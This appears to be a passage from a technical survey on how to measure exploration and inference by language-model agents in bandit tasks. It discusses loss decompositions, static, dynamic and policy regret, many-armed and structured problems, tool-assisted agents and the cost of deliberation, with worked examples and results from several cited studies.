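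The table gives both losses in percentage points. The last column is the optimal policy's 68% minus both losses. Low and high effort are settings for how long a model reasons before replying.

| Agent | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
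| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61% |

People and high-effort GPT-5 did almost equally well, but people collected nearly ideal evidence and misjudged some of it, whereas GPT-5 collected worse evidence and judged it almost perfectly. Extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0 across the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested at both reasoning settings. The amount of reasoning does not explain the larger gain in inference, because gpt-oss-20b wrote more tokens for each sampling decision than for the final answer.

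The two reductions are hard to compare directly because sampling loss has less room to fall. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost independently of the colours it had seen and lost only 7.3 points by doing so, whereas an agent that sampled perfectly and then guessed would lose 43. Inference still improved more in proportion, since extended reasoning removed about 80% of the inference loss and a little under 40% of the sampling loss.

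The split between the two losses is also imperfect. An agent uses its beliefs to decide which button to press, so faulty beliefs can lead to poor sampling. Guiomar and colleagues simulated an otherwise near-optimal agent that gave too much weight to early or late evidence. Its inference loss rose by 17 to 21 points, and its sampling loss rose by 3 to 4. Invalid replies also add to sampling loss, because pressing a hidden button reveals nothing. Extended reasoning still reduced inference loss much more than sampling loss (10.4 points against 3.9) in games without invalid sampling choices.

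### When the best sampler looks greedy

In this task, an agent gathers evidence optimally by pressing the available button most likely to be the red one. A red result multiplies the odds on that button by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green result divides them by five. Pressing the most likely button therefore either strengthens the case for it or quickly eliminates it, while pressing a button that the agent has almost ruled out rarely changes the answer. An agent that spread its presses evenly would do worse, even though it would look more exploratory.

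Always pressing the most probable button is not optimal in every setting. With three buttons, none hidden, and a favoured button that shows red only 70% of the time, it falls slightly short of the optimum, by at most 0.23 points. The agent also gives up no reward by sampling in this task, so a low sampling loss does not show that it would give up reward in a bandit problem to learn about a neglected arm.

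One 15-round game shows how extended reasoning helps with inference. Button C had shown red in five of seven presses, A in three of four, and B and D in one of two each. Multiplying a factor of 1.8 for each red and 1/5 for each other result gives 1.8³/5 = 1.17 for A, 1.8⁵/25 = 0.76 for C, and 0.36 each for B and D. A is therefore the most probable, at 44%, and was the right answer. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b mentioned only two reds from C and chose C. At high effort, it counted every press and chose A.

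The model's reasoning at high effort was still faulty, because it compared the buttons' shares of red results, 75% against 71%. By that rule, a button that showed red on its only press would beat one that showed red on nine of ten presses, although the second is 22 times as likely to be the favoured button. A low inference loss means that the model usually names the right button, but it could do so using a rule that would fail on other evidence.

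### Splitting regret itself

Guiomar and colleagues' losses are differences in success rate. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, apply the same idea to regret. Their agents walk through mazes and grids of rooms, collecting balls of different values, and return to the same layout over several episodes. After each episode, a program works out the highest return available to someone who knows only what the agent has seen so far. The regret then splits exactly:

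exploration gap = highest possible return − highest return given what the agent has seen

exploitation gap = highest return given what the agent has seen − agent's return

In their example, the highest possible return is 15. The agent first earns 9, the most it can get from what it knows, so its regret of 6 is all exploration gap. In the next episode, it takes an unfamiliar route and earns only 3, which doubles its regret to 12. But it has now found a way to earn 12 in future, so its exploration gap falls from 6 to 3, and the remaining 9 points of regret are exploitation gap. Regret alone makes the second episode look worse, even though the agent learned more in it.

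The method needs rewards that never vary and a program that can find the best route from partial knowledge. In a bandit problem with random rewards, the arm that looks best on the evidence can be a bad one, and an agent that ignores the evidence can pick the best arm by luck. The exploitation gap could therefore be negative in a single run, and the split would be meaningful only as an average over many runs.

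### Exploiting and exploring in separate tests

Harris and Slivkins tested the two abilities in different tasks, so they did not have to divide a score. In the exploitation tests, a program writes the whole history and the model makes a single choice, so it has no later rounds to plan for. The five-armed version, in which GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, is close to a pure test of arithmetic, because the right answer is the arm with the highest average in the prompt.

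Errors on such a test can add little regret. An agent that tries every arm of the standard instance ten times and then commits to the arm with the highest average has a regret of about 12 over 100 rounds. If a model chose that arm for the agent, but 20% of the time misread the averages and named another arm at random, the regret would rise by only about 1 point. The increase is small because the arm with the highest average is often not the best arm.

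In a harder version, a television screen shows a list of numbers, called the context. Each button's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise, and each button has its own weights. The model sees the earlier rounds and a new list, and has to choose the button with the highest expected reward. A short table of averages cannot summarize this history, so the program cannot do the work for the model by counting. Harris and Slivkins compared the models with linear regression, a standard statistical method for estimating such weights.

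With two buttons and two numbers on the screen, the GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. When Harris and Slivkins let GPT-4 run Python, it overtook GPT-5.2, which suggests that calculation was a large part of GPT-4's difficulty. On a larger version with five buttons, five numbers and 1,000 earlier rounds, GPT-4o chose correctly about 60% of the time with the best history summary they tried, well below linear regression.

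Running code did not help when the model also had to decide what to calculate. In another test, the context was a description of a room containing, for example, a bear, a key and an apple, and the payoffs followed rules that no weighted sum could capture. Linear regression was right 70% of the time. Every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse, and GPT-4o with Python did worst.

In the exploration tests, the model instead proposed a few promising arms from a very large set, and the algorithm UCB1 then played those arms for 1,000 rounds. In one test, the arms were 1,682 films and the rewards came from the ratings of 943 real users. The table shows the average total reward per user, out of a possible 1,000.

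| Who proposed the films | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Random choice | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

UCB1 chose among the proposed films in every row, so the differences within a column come from the proposals. The differences between columns are harder to explain. Mistral's total may have fallen at 19 films because its extra proposals were worse, or because UCB1 needed more rounds to test them.

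GPT-4o also did well at proposing titles for research papers from their abstracts. The reward measured how close a title's meaning was to that of the true title. On papers about general relativity, GPT-4o's five suggestions led to an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for a method that picked similar titles from a pool of real ones.

This kind of exploration depends on knowledge of films and papers. The model never had to decide whether to return to an arm after a bad start, which is where GPT-4 failed in 2024. A model could do very well on these tests and still have many suffix failures in a bandit problem.

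### From a formula to a calculator

Choi and colleagues varied how much of UCB the model had to carry out itself. They ran their question-passing task with Qwen-7B and two peer agents that were correct 60% and 40% of the time. They told the model in the prompt that a rarely used peer might be underexplored. One version added the UCB formula, and another added the precomputed scores. In another condition, UCB made the choices without the model. The table gives the regret and the share of runs in which the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

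| Who does what | Runs locked onto the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Model with the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Model with calculated UCB scores | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB without the model | 0.0% | 9.8 |

Without the ablation, an experimenter would know only that the model had 10.2 points more regret than UCB. The ablation shows that giving the model the rule removes 6.5 of those points, and having a program do the arithmetic removes another 3.6. The last 0.1 remains even when the model only has to pick from finished scores. The model's other 9.8 points of regret equal what UCB itself incurs while learning which peer is better.

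The percentages fit 30 runs per row, the number in Choi and colleagues' main experiment, which would make them 15, 7, 0 and 0 runs. If so, a drop as large as the one from 15 to 7 would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and one as large as the drop from 7 to 0 about 1% of the time. The runs must have been longer than the main experiment's 50 rounds, since a regret of 20.0 at a gap of 0.2 means 100 choices of the worse peer.

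The 3.6 points could come from arithmetic errors or from the model not acting on correct arithmetic. Schmied and colleagues separated the two by checking the UCB scores in a model's reasoning, and found that their largest Gemma 2 model mostly failed to act on correct scores. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports the opposite problem in a three-armed version of the test. Qwen2.5-7B identified the right arm in 13.7% of steps and chose it in 41.6% of those steps. Guessing would identify the right arm a third of the time, so many of its replies probably contained no usable calculation. Both models would have high regret with the formula in the prompt, but a calculator should help Qwen more than Gemma.

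An even simpler fault, copying the most frequent past action, can look like poor exploration. Schmied and colleagues generated histories of random actions, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and recorded the model's next choice. The smallest Gemma 2 model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm had given low rewards. The largest did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the arm with the best rewards instead. Both habits can lead to suffix failure in a full run, but the smallest model failed to use the rewards, whereas the largest used them and explored too little.

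### What models write about exploring

Reasoning models write out their thinking, which might show why they fail. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model's choices match its stated plans. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions in seven datasets of real measurements. Each dataset had between 301 and about 159,000 candidates. The model could test only 30 to 100 of them, in ten batches, and saw each batch's results before choosing the next.

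Exploration came up in 92% of the models' reasoning traces. Akke and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with the novelty of the candidates that followed. One measure of novelty was the number of components in which a candidate differed from those already tested. The researchers corrected for exploration being easier early in a search.

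Stated intention did not correlate with this novelty or with how rare the chosen components were, and it correlated only weakly with how much new ground the batch covered. On average, the reasoning models stayed closer to candidates already in the prompt than every statistical method did, except one that changes a single component of the best candidate so far. An explicit instruction to explore changed none of the measures.

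Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but cannot identify the uncertain parts of the search space. They attribute this to the list of past results in the prompt, which seems to draw the models towards similar candidates. To test this, they gave the models a tool containing a statistical model of the data, then removed the list so that the models could learn about past results only through the tool. The tool made the correlation between intention and novelty positive, and removing the list strengthened it. The models then explored uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does.

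This is good evidence that the list matters, but weaker evidence that the intention was sincere. When a model has a tool with settings for more or less exploration, a mention of exploring in its trace may simply accompany the matching setting. The change in behaviour had no detectable effect on the quality of the discovered candidates, though seven data sets are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

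Akke and colleagues also tested inference in a way that did not require knowing what the models ought to believe. A rational agent does not expect its confidence in a candidate to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it would already have changed its confidence. Beliefs that tend to fall after being high and rise after being low are therefore a sign of overreaction to new data. Measurement error produces the same pattern, because a reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. After correcting for this error, they still found overreaction in every model. This suggests that poor search came from both faulty inference and a poor choice of candidates, although the models' own accounts described sensible exploration.

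### Scoring the model or the system

Qwen-7B's regret of 9.9 with calculated scores measures the model and a program together. The program did the arithmetic, and the model only had to pick the larger of two numbers. This is the right score for someone who wants to use the whole system, since the calculator will be available in practice. But it is a poor guide to what the model would do in a new task for which nobody has written a calculator.

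A system that combines a language model with a tool should also be compared with the tool alone. In Choi and colleagues' system, the model added nothing, since UCB alone had a regret of 9.8. The agents in Akke and colleagues' study could call the same statistical models they were competing against. On average they did not beat the best of these models, and they explored less than the tool they were calling did in its exploring settings. Harris and Slivkins' film test had the opposite result. When they kept UCB1 but replaced the language model with random proposals, the reward with ten films fell from 735 or 672 to 570, so the language models had contributed something that the algorithm lacked.

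It also matters whether the model decides to use the tool. Choi and colleagues' program supplied the scores without the model requesting them. If a model with access to Python wrote its own version of UCB and followed it, its regret would be just as close to UCB's, but the model would have both chosen the strategy and carried it out. There is a good case for counting that result as the model's own score. The experimenter would still have to report whether the prompt named UCB, since the formula alone improved Qwen-7B's result by 6.5 points.

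In another of Choi and colleagues' experiments, four different models answered difficult science questions and could each consult one other model per round. When the models chose their own partners, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 rounds. Having an algorithm related to UCB choose the partners instead made the selections more balanced and lowered regret. The models still wrote all the answers, but the lower regret is weak evidence of their ability to explore, because the algorithm made the choices that regret measures.

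Regret also leaves out the money and time that tools require. Harris and Slivkins paid about $70 and waited more than six hours for GPT-4 to finish one test with Python, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without it. Linear regression, which scored at least as well, needs almost no computing time.

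## Tasks that call for a different comparison

The usual test compares the agent with greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling on a few unrelated arms with fixed means, over enough rounds to try each arm many times. It assumes that the experimenter knows the best arm, that the agent's choices do not affect later rewards, and that making decisions uses no time or other resources. When one of these assumptions fails, the three policies can become weak baselines, or regret can favour the wrong behaviour.

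### More arms than the run can test

With 1,000 arms and 1,000 rounds, UCB uses every round to try a new arm, because an untried arm always has the highest score. If the arms' means are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, its regret is about 500, the same as for random choice.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) place the boundary for many-armed problems at K = √T, where K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. A problem with five arms and 100 rounds falls below it, but the ten and 20 arms that Schmied and colleagues tested over 50 rounds lie above it. When arm means come from a distribution that puts many arms near the top, no policy can have an average regret much smaller than the lesser of √T and K. Trying every arm once already produces regret proportional to K.

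The remedy is to pick about √T arms at random and ignore the rest. In the example with 1,000 arms, the best arm in a random set of 32 has a mean of about 0.97. Playing that arm throughout would lose about 30 points, and trying each of the 32 once adds about 15. The agent needs more rounds to identify that arm, but its regret can stay far below 500.

Bayati and colleagues simulated several policies 400 times on problems of this type. Greedy did very well, and greedy restricted to a random subset of the arms had the lowest regret.

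Greedy explores here without any bonus for uncertainty, which is easiest to see when rewards are 0 or 1. After one try of each of 100 arms, about 50 have returned 1. Greedy plays one of these until it returns 0, then switches to another that has never returned 0. An arm with a mean of 0.5 lasts two more rounds on average, and one with a mean of 0.98 lasts 50, so greedy drops poor arms quickly. On the standard five-armed instance, only about two arms return 1 on the first try, so greedy soon runs out of alternatives.

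For 0/1 rewards, Bayati and colleagues prove that greedy's regret over T rounds with K arms is at most of order max(K, T/K), ignoring logarithms. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this bound is 2,000 for five arms, 100 for 100 arms and 1,000 for 1,000 arms. Jedor and Louëdec (2021) argue in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* that greedy is the best practical compromise for many problems with a large number of arms.

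These results depend on many arms being nearly as good as the best one. If one arm had a mean of 0.6 and the other 999 had 0.4, no policy could reliably find the best arm in 1,000 rounds, and greedy would have no special advantage.

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Exploration*, proposes a policy that stops looking for new arms once it has a good enough one. It usually plays the arm with the highest estimated mean. In a share of rounds that starts near 100% and falls to 50% by round 100 and 9% by round 1,000, it may explore instead. An arm then qualifies only if

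expected improvement × surprisal ≥ 0.1

Expected improvement is the average amount by which the arm's mean would exceed the leader's estimated mean v, counting cases where it falls short as 0. Surprisal measures how unlikely the usual choice rule is to pick the arm, and is capped at 10. For an untried arm whose mean could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected improvement is (1 − v)²/2. This is 0.08 when v is 0.6, and the arm qualifies easily. When v is 0.9, it falls to 0.005, so the product of expected improvement and surprisal is at most 0.05, which is too low to qualify. The policy therefore tries no new arms while v is above about 0.86, however many remain untried.

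Osband compared this rule with Thompson sampling and a version of epsilon-greedy, using 100 repetitions of 1,000 rounds. With ten arms, the rule matched Thompson sampling. As the number of arms grew, its regret stayed nearly flat while the other two policies' regret rose. The means came from the same uniform distribution that the rule assumed, and Osband warns that other distributions can make the rule stop exploring too early. The other two policies also had to choose among all the arms, and the experiment did not include greedy on a random subset, the strongest policy in Bayati and colleagues' simulations.

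A language model that picks from 1,000 products over 200 rounds should also be compared with a policy limited to a subset of the products. With 0/1 rewards, the subset would contain about 14 products. Beating UCB on the full list would show only that the model did better than trying a new product every round, because UCB tries each product once before repeating any.

### Arms that share a structure

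Standard bandit policies estimate each arm's reward separately. In many tasks, one arm's reward gives information about the others. A shop that sells little at $20 can expect to sell little at $21, but Thompson sampling with a separate prior for each price has to try both prices to learn this.

Mohammadi (*Learning to bid and bundle*, 2026) simulated an online florist who sells 15 bouquets over a season of 20 periods. In each period the florist chooses a bid for a search advertisement and a discount on a bouquet bought with a vase. The florist learns three unknown facts about demand over 500 seasons. Regret is the revenue lost, in dollars, compared with a seller who knows demand and plans perfectly. In the strong market such a seller earns $804 a season.

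| Policy | Regret, strong market | Regret, average over markets |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling over 256 fixed bid and discount pairs | 63,190 | 72,905 |
| Best fixed pair, known from the start | 4,674 | 7,443 |
| Greedy with a demand model | 11.4 | 74.0 |
| Thompson sampling with the model, one draw per season | 37.4 | 109.4 |
| Thompson sampling with the model, one draw per period | 25.4 | 33.6 |

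Thompson sampling over the 256 pairs treats each pair as an unrelated arm, so trying each one once would take more than half of the 500 seasons. A fixed pair also cannot respond to the remaining stock, but this explains only about 7% of Thompson sampling's regret, since the best fixed pair loses 4,674. Most of the rest comes from learning 256 separate averages when three numbers would be enough.

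The greedy policy in the table uses a model of how demand depends on the bid and the discount, and plans each season with its current estimates. Its regret of 11.4 over 500 seasons is about 1.4% of one season's revenue. An agent with a regret of 5,000 would easily beat the unstructured Thompson sampling, but its regret would still be more than 400 times that of this greedy policy. If the prompt gives a language model facts about demand, the reference policy should get them too, as with informative action names.

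Greedy can also fail badly on the same problem. In another experiment, the starting beliefs gave 98% probability to a world in which advertising brings almost no extra clicks. The greedy planner therefore bid nothing and received no evidence about advertising. It did not bid in any of 200 runs of 1,000 seasons, and it lost $465 a season, more than half of what the informed seller earned. Each Thompson sampling draw had a 2% chance of picking a world in which advertising worked. With 20 draws a season, Thompson sampling placed its first bid after about three seasons, and its total regret was 2,004.

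*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition that separates the problems where greedy succeeds from those where it fails. The agent knows a list of possible reward functions, one of which is true, and each function assigns a mean reward to every arm. A problem is self-identifiable if learning the mean of any inferior arm is enough to prove that the arm is inferior. Greedy has logarithmic regret on these problems. If the condition fails, the list contains a decoy, which is a false reward function whose best arm is actually inferior but has the same mean under both the false and true functions. Greedy can then choose that arm forever, because nothing it observes contradicts the false function.

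Two arms whose means add up to 1 are a simple self-identifiable case. An agent that keeps choosing an arm with a mean of 0.4 learns that the other must have a mean of 0.6. The standard instance is also self-identifiable if the agent knows in advance that one arm has a mean of 0.6 and the rest have 0.4. Without that knowledge, the agent can't rule out that an arm with a mean of 0.4 is the best of the five, so greedy can get stuck on it. In the florist's problem, never bidding is a decoy because it earns the same whether or not clicks respond to bids, and it would be the best plan if they did not.

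A decoy can make greedy fail, but it doesn't always. Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy has a positive probability of failing permanently when it starts with one sample of each arm, though that probability can be very small. The florist's greedy planner did well in the strong market because its first estimates already led it to bid.

Greedy has been found to fail on almost all instances of several common structures, including those where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its features. It can succeed when the best arm depends on a context that varies enough from round to round, because the changing context leads it to try different arms anyway.

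On a self-identifiable problem, greedy has sublinear regret, but so does any algorithm that drops an arm after proving it inferior. A language model's low regret on such a problem is therefore weak evidence that it can explore.

### Rewards that change over time

When means change, regret has two versions. Let μ(i, t) be the mean of arm i in round t, and Aₜ again the arm the agent chooses. Static regret, like ordinary regret, compares the agent with the best single arm over the whole run:

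static regret = maxᵢ Σₜ μ(i, t) − Σₜ μ(Aₜ, t)

Dynamic regret compares each choice with the best arm in that round:

dynamic regret = Σₜ maxᵢ μ(i, t) − Σₜ μ(Aₜ, t)

Suppose red has a mean of 0.6 and blue 0.4 for 50 rounds, and then they swap for another 50.

| Play over 100 rounds | Expected points | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red throughout | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Random choice | 50 | 0 | 10 |
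| Red for 60 rounds, then blue | 58 | −8 | 2 |
| Red for 50 rounds, then blue | 60 | −10 | 0 |

Playing either arm throughout earns 50 points, so an agent that ignores the swap has no static regret, and neither does one that chooses at random. Both have a dynamic regret of 10, while an agent that notices the swap ten rounds late comes close to the best possible score.

Greedy does poorly here because its average gives old rewards the same weight as new ones. After 50 rounds on red, its average for red is about 0.60, and 50 more rounds at 0.4 lower it only to 0.50. If blue averaged 0.4 in a few early tries, greedy never returns to it. A policy that discards old data is a fairer comparison. When Mohammadi made the florist's market weaken every 40 seasons, policies that used only the last 40 seasons of data had about a third less regret than those that used all the data.

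No agent can reach zero dynamic regret if the best arm changes without warning. The score therefore needs a reference policy based on how the rewards tend to change, but not on their actual values.

Zhang and colleagues tested people and models on a task in which all four arms drift. The means start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and follow

next mean = 0.9836 × current mean + 0.0164 × 50 + random noise

Each mean is pulled towards 50, and without the noise its distance from 50 would halve about every 42 rounds. The fourth arm's initial lead soon shrinks, and the noise can put any arm ahead. The run lasted 300 rounds. Regret was the highest reward from any arm in each round minus the agent's own reward, a form of dynamic regret. It used actual rewards instead of means, so even an agent that always chose the arm with the highest mean would have some regret.

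The 31 people had the lowest regret. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse, as did UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. Reasoning reduced the models' regret substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to people and beat the three algorithms. Beating those algorithms is not very demanding here, because their guarantees hold only when the arms' mean rewards are fixed. UCB and the models both concentrated heavily on the leading arm by about round 50 and adjusted late, while people balanced their choices more steadily.

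An average score can also hide a complete failure to adapt. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested models on a two-armed task in which the better arm changes three times in each run. Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on records of human choices, picked the same arm on all 800 trials. That arm was the better one 49% of the time, so Minitaur scored almost the same as random choice (50%).

The probability Minitaur assigned to that arm varied, but only between 56% and 93%, so a rule that always picks the more probable arm would never switch. Sampling from the probabilities would have picked the other arm in some rounds. The failure is therefore partly due to the rule that turns probabilities into choices.

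Aligning runs at each change of the better arm measures adaptation more clearly. Intern-Decision, a 4-billion-parameter model built for fast choices, picked the new best arm in 42% of the first five trials after a change and in 91% of trials 15 to 19. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 55% in the later trials. Suffix failures would not work as a measure here, since an agent may be right to ignore a formerly best arm in the second half of a run.

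### People as the reference

People are a useful reference for changing tasks because they need no tuning and adapt without being told how the rewards drift. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people and models worked under different conditions. People saw coloured buttons, had to remember earlier rewards and earned a bonus for doing well, while the models received a complete written record every round. The experiment also used only three reward sequences, generated in advance, so the ranking could partly reflect features of those sequences. Each model setting had 15 runs.

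Short tasks show little difference between people and models. On Zhang and colleagues' two-armed task with fixed means and ten rounds, agents' regret differed by about as much as one wrong choice adds. Over 300 rounds of the same kind of task, models with advanced reasoning came close to UCB. People therefore had an advantage in the drifting task but not in the simple one.

A model can score better than people while choosing differently. Hou used the Horizon task, in which a person chooses between two arms with either one or six free choices left. People picked the arm they knew less about 10 percentage points more often with six choices left than with one, because information is worth more when more choices remain. Given the same histories, the models' probability of picking that arm changed by between −0.5 and 2.6 points. The comparison included only six people, but the gap was clear for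 all eight models.

When the models played the Horizon task themselves, a 4-billion-parameter model called Nox averaged 56.2 points per choice, compared with 50.0 for random choice and 54.6 for a simple learning model fitted to people's choices. Nox did well despite responding little to the number of choices left, so an experimenter would prefer it as a decision-maker but not as a simulation of people.

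### Rewards that react to the agent

The formulas for static and dynamic regret keep the rewards as they were and change only the agent's choices. If a customer, rival or market reacts to those choices, different choices would have led to different rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret is inadequate in this case and define policy regret instead. Write rₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ) for the reward in round t after a given sequence of choices. Then

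policy regret = maxᵢ E[Σₜ rₜ(i, …, i)] − E[Σₜ rₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ)]

The first term is what the agent would have earned by choosing arm i from the beginning, including every reaction to it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous choice.

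| Agent's play over 100 rounds | Points | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The agent that always defects faces an opponent who defects from round two onward. Defection was the best reply to those moves, so the agent's ordinary regret is 0. If it had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the agent would have earned 196 more points. That difference is its policy regret. An agent that always cooperates has no policy regret but positive ordinary regret, because ordinary regret assumes that it could have defected in all 100 rounds without changing the opponent's moves. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues more generally that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

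Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, an opponent might give a reward of 0 forever after one particular first move, and an agent that happens to make that move can never undo it. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, an agent can achieve low policy regret by keeping each choice for a block longer than that memory. Against the copying opponent, ten rounds of cooperation after a block of defection earn 27 points, while ten rounds of defection after a block of cooperation earn 14. These totals let the agent see that cooperation earns more, which it could not see from single rounds.

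In one version of Mohammadi's florist problem, customers also react to the seller's choices. Patient customers wait when the discount falls below its recent level, hoping that it will recover. The seller records each of them as a lost sale and comes to believe that the market is weaker than it is. In a weak market with very patient customers, the learning policies earned 80% to 84% of what a fully informed seller earns when nobody waits. Even a seller who knew demand perfectly but planned as if customers never wait earned 85%. A policy that held one discount for the whole season earned 94%, since a constant discount gives nobody a reason to wait.

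The same caution applies to tests of language models in repeated games. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measured the regret of existing models in online learning, where rewards can follow any sequence, and in repeated games between several players. It tested whether regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds and found cases in which regret grew linearly. It also proposed training models directly on regret, which requires no examples of correct choices, and found that models trained this way can behave like known learning algorithms. Because the paper measures regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, a model in a game like the one above could have no regret and still earn only a third of what cooperation would have earned. Tests of this kind should therefore report the points earned as well as the regret.

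### When nobody knows the best action

Calculating regret requires knowing the reward of the best action, but real decisions reveal only the reward of the action taken. A simulator can supply the missing outcomes by carrying out every option. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated financial market that is about to crash. The agent chooses between two interventions. One makes traders with borrowed money sell half their holdings before the shock, and the other places a standing offer to buy. Which is better depends on what drives the crash in that market.

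The agent can run up to eight experiments in a laboratory copy of the market before committing to one of two interventions. The simulator then carries out both interventions eight times each on a target copy with different random events. Regret is the average outcome of the better intervention minus the average outcome of the chosen one. It is exact for those eight repetitions but only an estimate of what would happen on average in that market.

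Lu and colleagues created 24 new markets and collected 48 decisions per condition from Luna, a version of ChatGPT 5.6.4. Two other versions produced too few usable decisions for the planned comparison.

| What the model could use | Mean regret | Better intervention chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Initial description only | 8.88 | 30 of 48 |
| Experiments that returned irrelevant results | 6.51 | 33 of 48 |
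| Laboratory with a changing mix of traders | 3.79 | 37 of 48 |
| Laboratory with a fixed mix of traders | 2.66 | 44 of 48 |

Access to the laboratory with a changing mix reduced regret by 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 9.5. It is less clear that the evidence from the experiments caused the improvement, because the laboratory's advantage over irrelevant results from another market was 2.7 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 6.3. Some of the gain may come from using the tools at all, or from general information about crashes.

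Comparing the two laboratories tests whether a more realistic simulation helps. In the target market, traders shift towards whichever of two strategies has recently made more money. One laboratory reproduces this shift, while the other keeps the mix of strategies fixed. Lu and colleagues call the first laboratory "adaptive", but the word describes the simulated traders, not how the agent selects its experiments. Regret was 1.1 points higher in the adaptive laboratory than in the fixed one (interval −2.0 to 3.8), so the extra realism could have helped or hurt.

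A few decisions can change this difference. The four mistakes with the fixed laboratory lost about 32 points each, and the 11 with the adaptive one lost about 17 each. Mean regret is averaged over 48 decisions, so two more mistakes of 32 points would have raised the fixed laboratory's mean by 1.3 and reversed the order.

CrashGym's laboratory also requires little exploration. It offers only three different experiments, and repeating one returns the same result, so eight calls are more than enough to see every result. Lu and colleagues note that the next step is to compare the agent with a fixed schedule of experiments, which would test whether the agent chooses experiments well.

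Recorded measurements can replace a simulator when an experimenter can try every option beforehand. In *NCCL-BOT*, Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues (2026) studied a library that moves data between graphics processors and chooses among several methods for each transfer. They measured every method 100 times, then let bandit policies choose, showing each policy only the time of the method it chose.

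In such records, the first ten or so measurements of each method include slow start-up work. During a replay, a policy that rarely uses a method keeps receiving those slow measurements, even late on, when a real system would have finished the start-up. Using the method's usual time instead ignores the real delay in switching to it. Shteingart and colleagues report both versions, whose errors go in opposite directions.

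### Charging for deliberation

An experimenter can convert the cost of a model call into reward points and add it to the score:

net regret = regret + c × number of calls

where c is the cost of one call in points. Suppose a reasoning model has a regret of 8 over 100 rounds of the standard instance, and UCB has 9. The model gains 1 point from 100 calls, so it is worth using only if a call costs less than 0.01 points. At 10,000 tokens per call and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the 100 calls cost $1, and the model pays for itself only if a point is worth more than that. Its advantage would be worthless for choosing advertisements that earn a few cents a click but could be well worth buying in a clinical trial.

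The same calculation applies to gathering information. In a planning task that Hou used, an agent can uncover the values along several routes before choosing one. People paid for each value in the original experiment, but the models uncovered them for free. Qwen3.5-4B uncovered 15.5 values on average and earned 17.4 points, and Jev, a commercial decision model, uncovered 3.3 and earned 8.2. If each value cost more than about 0.75 points, Jev would have the higher net score. A report could therefore give net scores at several prices instead of a single ranking at a price of zero.

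An agent that decides slowly also makes fewer choices in a given time. In the Horizon task, Hou found that Qwen3.5-4B took about 16 seconds to write a long answer and 0.05 seconds to choose directly. In an hour, it could make about 220 choices with long answers or nearly 70,000 by choosing directly. A fairer test would compare total reward over a fixed time when opportunities arrive continuously, as in online advertising, but speed hardly matters when they arrive slowly, as with patients in a trial.

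The longer answers did not always lead to better choices. On a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning, Llama-3.1-8B was right 25.9% of the time with free text and 31.4% without it. The free-text version produced many invalid replies, and the two versions differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

When a good default already exists, the comparison should include always using that default. The library in Shteingart and colleagues' study has a built-in cost model that picked the fastest method in about 80% of cases. In the replay, a bandit policy that started from the cost model's predictions reduced the average loss from 6.1% to 1.6%, mostly by correcting a few large errors. Where the cost model was already right, exploration typically caused a loss of about 1%.

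The replay left out the time needed to measure each transfer and keep the processors in agreement. On real hardware, the learning policies moved data up to 24% faster than the built-in method on one group of machines, and 1% to 6% slower on another. They were slower than the built-in method on small transfers in both groups, partly because of that overhead. Shteingart and colleagues do not claim an overall gain from the complete system.
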